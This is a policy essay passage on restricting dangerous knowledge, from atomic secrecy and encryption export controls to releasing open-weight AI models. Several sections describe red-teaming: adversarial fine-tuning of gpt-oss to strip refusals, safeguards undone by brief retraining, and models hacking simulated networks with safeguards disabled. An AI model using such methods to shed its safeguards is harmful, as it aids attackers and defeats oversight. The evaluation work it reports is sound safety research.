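The United States has tried several of these policies. The strictest began with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which adopted the secrecy rules of the wartime bomb project. An early draft would have restricted only the related technology and left basic science free. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Congress found it too hard to separate the two and controlled almost everything. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

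Restricted data was secret from the moment it was produced, even if the person who produced it had never worked for the government. Most other secrets require an official to decide that a document should be classified. Reynolds describes a small company that applied for a patent and learnt that its invention contained a highly secret idea for producing bomb material. The law barred its staff from access to their own invention until investigators had cleared them. In 1953 a former bomb scientist asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe in which to keep calculations he had done in his own laboratory. The request alarmed the Commission because he had no security clearance and officials thought he could not get one.

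The secrecy did not keep the bomb from other countries for long. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies who had worked inside the wartime project before the Act existed. Congress had wanted to guard a lead over an enemy, but the Act also barred sharing with Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped build the American bomb. The main effect of that ban was to make Britain repeat the work before it tested its own bomb in 1952.

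Secrecy also held back industry. In 1954 Congress rewrote the law so that companies could build nuclear power stations and the government could help friendly countries to do the same. The new law let officials release restricted data if there was no "undue risk", while the old one had required that publication not harm national security. Even so, in the 1960s the Commission asked four American companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The companies stopped, although European firms had already begun similar work. Pakistan later built its centrifuges from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands, where American secrecy law had no force.

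Besides imposing secrecy, the Act made the government the owner of all bomb material in the country and forbade anyone to produce it without permission. No private group is known to have built an atomic bomb, and control of the material probably did more to prevent this than control of the information. Since the two always operated together, we can't tell from the history how well secrecy would have worked alone. That matters a great deal for Joy's argument, because the technologies it concerns have no equivalent of uranium.

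### The hydrogen bomb article

The hardest test of the government's power over privately produced information came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland opposed nuclear weapons and thought secrecy was preventing a proper public debate about them. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that the article would help other countries build the bomb.

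Judge Robert Warren temporarily stopped publication on 9 March and issued a longer injunction on 26 March. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, he reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Kantrowitz drew much the same line between public debate and technical detail.

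Warren's comparison makes sense only if the injunction could keep the information secret, and there were early signs that it could not. In a talk recorded by Minnesota Public Radio (1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter, Joe Manning, to public libraries for a week. Manning found enough for an article on thermonuclear weapons, which the paper printed. The court order barred Knoll from telling his audience whether the article was accurate. Later in the case Warren issued a classified opinion, so the defendants could not read all the reasoning against them.

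The lawsuit drew more people to the subject. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote a letter about the case, and seven newspapers printed it although the government had classified it. Charles Hansen, who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, set out the main ideas in a letter to a senator. The government went to court to stop the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, from publishing Hansen's letter. On 16 September the Madison *Press Connection*, which sold 11,398 copies, printed it in a special edition with a crude diagram, according to Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"*. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press account from the time, reports that officials suspected some of the information had come from the government's own secret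 court filings.

The injunction therefore delayed the article by about six months and drew far more attention to it than it would otherwise have received. By going to court, the government also confirmed that Morland had got something right. The publication seems to have done little harm, since no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of it. Building one still requires an atomic bomb to set it off, the nuclear material and years of engineering, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen if someone published a recipe that needed no rare ingredients.

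### Classify it or leave it alone

During the Cold War the government also tried to restrict research that was not secret, for example by requiring review before publication and limiting what scientists could share with foreigners. In August 1982, about a hundred papers were withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego shortly before it began, after the Defense Department objected. Reynolds reports that most scientists in the 1980s thought such controls were too strict and did more harm than good.

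A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson examined the problem that year. It found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, mostly through espionage, purchases and other routes, with very little coming from universities or open scientific publications. The panel recommended leaving nearly all university research unrestricted, classifying the few projects that required it, and applying limited restrictions to a small grey area.

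President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, called for fundamental research to remain unrestricted as far as possible. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security required the government to control federally funded research of this kind, the government was to classify it. In principle, officials could no longer rely on vague labels such as "sensitive" to keep unclassified results out of journals. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive after the attacks of September 2001.

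This rule lets researchers find out before they start whether they may publish, and it requires officials to justify secrecy through a formal process instead of pressing a conference organiser over the telephone. But it leaves little room for the grey area that Corson's panel had identified. Classification works best when officials can see the danger in advance, and fundamental research often produces surprises. A university may discover that an unclassified project has produced something dangerous when the paper is already written and the data are on a dozen computers, a problem that later rules on pathogen research had to address. The directive's rule on classification also covers only federally funded work, so it has little bearing on AI models that companies pay for themselves, which now come under separate rules.

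### Encryption

Export controls on encryption are the closest precedent for controlling software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s the United States treated most strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages.

From 1992, companies could readily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values for an attacker to try, and each extra bit doubles that number. The 128-bit keys that American customers could buy had about 300 trillion trillion times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers.

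Strong encryption spread beyond the United States despite export controls. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. Officials allowed people to export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk of the same code. PGP's supporters therefore published the program as a book, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version back into a computer. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries.

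Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department told him in the early 1990s that he would need a licence as an arms dealer. He challenged the licensing rules in court in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that computer source code is a form of speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one, objecting that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no right to a prompt decision or proper review by a judge.

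Bernstein's victory was incomplete. The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Companies could then export consumer encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a binding decision from the appeals court. Pressure from industry and the spread of foreign products probably did at least as much as the lawsuit to end the old policy.

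It is hard to judge whether the controls were worthwhile, because the agencies that benefited from them don't publish what they read. They may have gained several years of easier spying, since most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. The harms are easier to see. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council estimated the lost sales at a few hundred million dollars a year or more. Foreign customers got weak protection, and so did some Americans, because companies disliked making two versions of every product. Software also kept the weak modes long after the law stopped requiring them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using this export-grade encryption, and then break it.

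## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Officials who restricted encryption believed its spread would help America's adversaries more than Americans, and their critics believed the opposite. Much of the wider argument about openness is also about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Bruns and the signatories of the July letter expect defenders to make better use of public knowledge. Joy expected attackers to make better use of it, and Anthropic acted on that fear when it gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. Who is right depends largely on the kind of knowledge being published.

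### What decides the balance

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written after the dispute over GPT-2, sets out the factors that make a publication more useful to attackers or to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe had noticed that both sides of that dispute were borrowing arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which in that field means warning a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, cited the same field when he justified publishing his team's language model in full, arguing that researchers need such tools to guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons about software flaws would hold for AI.

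Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another laboratory is about to publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every laboratory could use it, and argue that a researcher should ask what the whole field ought to do. That is the right question for a conference or funder writing rules, but a single laboratory with no influence over its rivals has less reason to accept it, because withholding its own result may protect nobody.

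Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Many will not follow the literature or understand it, and a paper may contain only a small part of what an attack requires. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what is published. A new scientific idea mainly helps very capable groups that had nearly found it themselves, code helps people who could not have written it, and model weights help people who could not have paid for the training.

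Defenders also gain less if they would have found the knowledge themselves or can't use it. Publication can give them an idea, draw more people into the search for a remedy, or warn them of a danger, though a warning helps little when the danger is already obvious. A remedy must also exist and reach the people at risk. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but replacing a flawed lock requires a visit to every building that uses it.

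The framework covers only deliberate misuse and defences against it. It leaves out the benefits of publication for medicine, industry and science, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

### A software flaw, a virus, a bomb and an AI model

Publication is easiest to justify for software flaws. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. New flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may well know of a flaw already. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing a flaw often improves security, provided the software's maker has had time to prepare a repair. Most of these advantages don't apply to physical locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that anyone with one ordinary key to a large building could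 work out its master key. He saw no simple and complete remedy except to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Research on how to make a virus more dangerous may help people prepare a vaccine, but sometimes nobody knows how to make a vaccine for that virus. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine decades after its discovery. Even a good vaccine has to go through trials and reach a very large number of people, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. The case for publication is stronger when a treatment could be ready reasonably soon, and when making the virus takes laboratory skills that people can't learn from a paper.

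A weapon design is almost no help to defenders. If American scientists had published their work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have been better able to destroy each other's cities but not to protect their own, since a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a shelter. People planning shelters need to know the size of the explosion and the danger from radiation, which a government can publish without explaining how to make the bomb. However, countries that both have the bomb may deter each other from using it. A design is also useless without the material, as with Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb.

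For AI, Shevlane and Dafoe were thinking mostly of systems that imitate people. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful and cannot be changed by a software update. Detection might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and accept false alarms, and attackers can adapt to a detector. The team behind Grover, a language model for writing fake news, found that articles which got past its detector remained harder to recognise unless the detector trained on many of them. Defenders are also often large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves, so they gain less from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

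That conclusion is harder to apply to today's models, which also find software flaws and answer questions about viruses. A scientific paper usually describes one discovery, but weights contain all of a model's abilities, and the developer can't easily release only the ones that favour defenders. The balance therefore has to be estimated separately for each threat, and a model that is good for software security could still be a bad one to release because of what it can do in biology.

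### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method for estimating how much risk open weights add compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. They applied it to software that automatically finds flaws in other software.

| Step | Their answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Name the threat and the attackers | Lone hackers, small groups or states find flaws automatically and exploit them |
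| Describe the risk without open models | Considerable, because skilled attackers already had automated tools and need only one flaw |
| Describe the existing defences | Several layers of protection, the same tools used for repair, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model |
| Judge how easily defenders can respond | Fairly easily, because AI improves their testing tools and they have better access to their own systems |
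| State the assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in using them, and stronger models do not upset the balance |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, because open models let amateurs produce images of a particular person, many run on a phone, and there were already real victims. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Some of the disagreement about open models came from people answering different parts of the question.

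Two of the answers in the table now need revision. The first is about how powerful the models are. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a test on the hardest simulated company network it has built. The network has stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). In April the institute had found that the best model then available got all the way through a much weaker network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

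Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A real company might have resisted the attack better, because nobody was watching the simulated network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the test is a good guide to what anyone could do if OpenAI published the weights, but a poor one to what OpenAI's customers can do. In 2025 the institute found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in these skills. The gap has recently been smaller, although the institute warned that open models might not match the latest jumps as quickly.

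The earlier answer that evidence from real attacks is lacking also needs revising. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in November in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency blamed freely available hacking software combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. We can't tell from this how much the open models added, because attackers evidently have access to closed models too. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses and were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

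Defenders are gaining too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. But a senior official at the agency expected AI to help attackers more at first, because automated defences were not mature enough to rely on. Repairs also protect only the organisations that install them, and getting repairs to the people who need them is increasingly the slowest step in dealing with software flaws.

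Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. In the spring of 2026 defenders had them, but only because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to them. The case for such a restriction weakens over time, because each flaw that defenders repair reduces what an attacker can do with the model.

### Whether AI helps novices with biology

Biology has no equivalent of a software update, so how much a model helps an attacker matters more than it does in software. Two trials of AI models from mid-2025 seem to have opposite results.

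In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt five tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Together, the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

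The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Among participants with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and they got further on average in almost every stage. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

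AI made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult written questions and programming problems relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

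The results are compatible. Even with a model more knowledgeable than an expert, a beginner could still be unable to do the work by hand. For an attacker in 2025, that practical work was probably a larger obstacle than getting the knowledge. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's point that knowledge helps attackers only if they can apply it. Neither trial shows much about people with some laboratory training, who are closer to the Goldilocks zone, or about the far stronger models of late 2026.

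The laboratory trial is directly relevant to open weights because Hong and colleagues used models with their safety filters switched off. Publishing the weights of similar models in 2025 would probably not have enabled many complete beginners to finish such work. The computer trial suggests publication would not have given them much new information either, since 89.6 per cent of participants said the hosted models' safeguards caused them little difficulty. Companies have since made their filters stricter. That raises the marginal risk of releasing an equally capable model, because people would now gain more by switching from a filtered service to an unfiltered download.

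### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. This was a much better test than checking whether the published version refused dangerous requests, because the retrained model almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its other abilities.

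OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether an attacker could alter the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that an attacker could not. Overall, the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the threshold, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

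The second was whether the release would add much to what other open models could already do in biology. On most tests, at least one of them scored about as well as the altered model. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The true gap may be smaller, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models in the same way.

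Both this comparison with other open models and the marginal-risk method are weak because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten developers in turn release models that each add 5 per cent to what attackers could do before, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they add 63 per cent. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ask what the whole field should do avoids this problem, as does a fixed threshold like the "High" level. A developer should show that its model is below the fixed threshold before citing the comparison in its favour.

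The tests gave OpenAI reasonable grounds for releasing this model, but they are weak evidence about more capable ones. They also measured only what attackers could do with the methods available in 2025, and people will still have the gpt-oss weights when better methods appear.

### Removing the knowledge before training

A developer might avoid some of this danger by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

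The filtered models did badly on questions about the dangerous subjects. They still did badly after O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Attackers usually need no more than a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after training. OpenAI had earlier tried milder filtering with gpt-oss, removing roughly half the data in several biological training sets, and saw no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Removing nearly all of the material seems to work much better than removing only part of it.

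This is the most promising result for people who want to publish weights safely, but the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it with the question. An extra safeguard helped, but none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who both supplied the information and retrained the model. Filtering therefore hinders people who rely on the model for dangerous facts much more than people who already have the documents and want help with them. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion weights, and a larger one might infer some of what its developers had left out.

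Filtering also works better for biology than for hacking. A model doesn't need much information about dangerous biological viruses to write good software. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing it, so a developer who removed that skill from a model would also take it away from defenders.

### The attack on HAWK

Publishing an attack can help defenders. HAWK was a method of making digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. Its designers, who included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, wanted it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). It was a candidate in a public competition run by NIST, the American standards agency.

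On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found a better way to attack HAWK. The attack halved HAWK's key strength, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. A method rated at 128 bits would drop to 64, making it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

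Every factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework favoured publication here. No working system depended on HAWK, so attackers had nothing to break into. The designers understood the result at once, and they could abandon HAWK without anyone having to install a fix. Keeping quiet would have been risky, because the discovery had taken only about 60 hours and $100,000, which a hostile government could easily afford. If NIST had adopted HAWK first, millions of devices might have depended on it by the time someone else found the weakness.

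The competition is meant to expose such failures. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) notes that several earlier candidates also failed, including one that researchers broke in about an hour on a laptop. Kantrowitz would have approved of a process that invites strangers to attack a design before anyone relies on it. The same announcement would have been much harder to justify if banks and passports already used the signature method, because replacing it would take years.

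The HAWK case does not justify releasing the model that found the weakness, because the designers needed only the attack. As *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) observes, Anthropic published the attack while the model remained unreleased. With the model, other people could have looked for weaknesses in methods already in use, with no obligation to publish what they found.

### What a deciding test would measure

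To judge whether a particular model's weights would help attackers more than defenders, a developer needs to measure the benefit to each. Most tests so far measure only the benefit to attackers.

That side matters more in biology, because a remedy may take years. The best evidence would be a larger version of the laboratory trial. One group would use the candidate model after experts had removed its safeguards and made it as capable as they could. The other would use the best tools already available, including open models and hosted models with their filters on. Some participants should have laboratory training, and all should work on harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. If about 6 per cent of people succeed without the new model, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5 per cent significance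 level. That is more than four times the size of the 2025 trial. It would be expensive, but probably not compared with training a leading model.

A developer that tests a model's hacking ability should also measure how much the model helps defenders. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. A model could meet that definition and still help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use it to find the same flaws first. Testers could check this by giving the model to both the attackers and the defenders of a realistic, actively monitored network, and comparing the number of successful break-ins with the number when neither side has it.

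Even that would leave out the time it takes to install repairs. Whether open release of a model that finds flaws favours attackers depends on whether they can use it to exploit flaws faster than most users install repairs. If they can, their advantage lasts until the existing flaws have been repaired.

Any such result will also go out of date as people find better ways to use the model. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer who plans to publish should want a model that passes by a wide margin.

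## How much time does withholding buy?

Withholding a technology usually delays other people's access to it but seldom prevents it. Two computer scientists replicated GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced it, and a court kept the hydrogen bomb article out of print for about as long. The value of such a delay depends on how long it lasts and what people do in that time.

Withholding delays public access at most until someone else replicates the work and releases it. If a rival builds an equivalent model in five months and then gives it away, a company that withholds its own model for two years delays access by only five months. A leak can end the delay much sooner.

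### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to the weights. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them. By mid-March a programmer had a LLaMA model running on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University had also turned the smallest model into a chat assistant for less than $600 by training it on answers from one of OpenAI's models.

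Every approved researcher had a complete copy, so a leak by one of them was enough to end Meta's control. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2. The leak therefore gave the public a model of this kind about four and a half months early, although Meta might have restricted Llama 2 more if the first version had not leaked.

### How far open models trail closed ones

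AI researchers estimate the replication lag by finding the date when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for major releases since May 2024 and found that several flagship open models were two to six months behind when their weights came out. The current leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

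A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day in a period. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three for January 2023 to October 2025.

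The estimated gap depends heavily on what counts as "clearly better". Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and when Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap grew from four months to six.

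Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the hacking lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

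In October, Barry reported Epoch AI's estimate for the next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*, but warn that some come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, so part of the gap opened after its release.

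| Period or date | Skill | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| 3 December 2026 | General | 3 months | Raschka |

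A single model's lag can vary widely by skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days in general ability, but AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that its hacking matched that of a closed model from June, about five months before its own weights came out. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, judged it significantly below the latest closed models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

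One reason for these differences is that closed models don't improve evenly. In April 2026, two of them made some of the largest jumps in hacking that AISI had ever recorded, and the lag in that skill was bound to grow until an open model made the same jump. Developers also concentrate on the skills that public tests measure. Epoch AI points to evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. A 2024 Epoch AI estimate of the lag, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

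The general figures probably make open models look closer than they are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used the open model DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although Raschka's method puts it only 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. They think the open models of summer 2026 are useful for programming. Companies also keep some models to themselves, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos-class models for about two months. A developer deciding whether to withhold something should therefore measure the lag from the day the first laboratory has it. That lag is longer than the one between public releases.

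### What shortens the lag

The most obvious way for rivals to catch up is to read papers, such as OpenAI's on GPT-3, and a publication policy controls those directly. Leaving out the details slows rivals less if they have already learned from the announcement which approach works.

Researchers also take what they know to their next employer. Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where many AI companies are based, voids most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A company can limit what departing researchers know by telling fewer employees how the whole system works, but its researchers will then find it harder to notice each other's mistakes. This happened to the German physicists who never heard about the boron in their graphite.

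Falling costs shorten the lag even if nobody leaks anything. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and released it less than six months later with a nearly equal score (148 against 150). The computing estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but the difference is large. Models are also getting cheaper to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card catch up with the best models in a year or less. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at breaking into the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Publishing efficient training methods makes costs fall faster, but withholding them would not stop chips from improving or rivals from finding their own methods.

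Distillation needs only another model's outputs, but sources disagree about how much of the original's ability it transfers. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House argued that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always is, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. If so, distillation shortens the lag less in the skills that matter most for security.

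A company can prevent most distillation by keeping a model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because rivals can't collect answers from a model they can't use. Once it sells access, it has to rely on limits and monitoring. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes shortening this part of the lag by having closed laboratories sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs.

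Theft can end the lag immediately, and withholding a model does not prevent it. Withholding may even make theft more attractive, because people can't download the weights. A company that withholds a model for safety therefore also needs good security for the weights. A publication policy can slow the spread of written methods and, for a time, distillation, but no company can do much about falling costs or employees who leave.

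### When a delay is worth it

Suppose that misuse of a published model causes 10 units of harm a year until defenders finish a fix, and 4 units a year afterwards. The fix takes four months. If the developer publishes at once, misuse causes 3.33 units of harm in the four months before the fix and 0.67 units in the two months after it, for a total of 4 units in the first six months.

Now suppose the developer waits six months and tells the defenders straight away, so that they finish the fix before publication. Nobody misuses the model during those six months, and misuse then begins at the lower rate. The delay avoids all 4 units, but the public loses half a year of the model's benefits. The delay is therefore worthwhile if those benefits are worth less than 8 units a year.

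If the defenders do nothing until publication, the delay postpones the four bad months but doesn't prevent them. It avoids only six months of misuse at the lower rate, which is 2 units, so it is worthwhile only if the benefits are worth less than 4 units a year.

| Delay | Harm avoided | The delay pays if yearly benefits are below |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, defenders prepare | 4 units | 8 units |
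| Six months, defenders do not prepare | 2 units | 4 units |
| Four months, defenders prepare | 3.33 units | 10 units |

In the case of the four-month delay, each month of waiting avoids 0.83 units of harm while defenders are working on the fix, but only 0.33 after they finish. If the benefits of publication are worth 6 units a year, or 0.5 a month, the developer should wait for the fix and then publish. Checking the defenders' progress is therefore a better way to decide when to publish than setting a date in advance.

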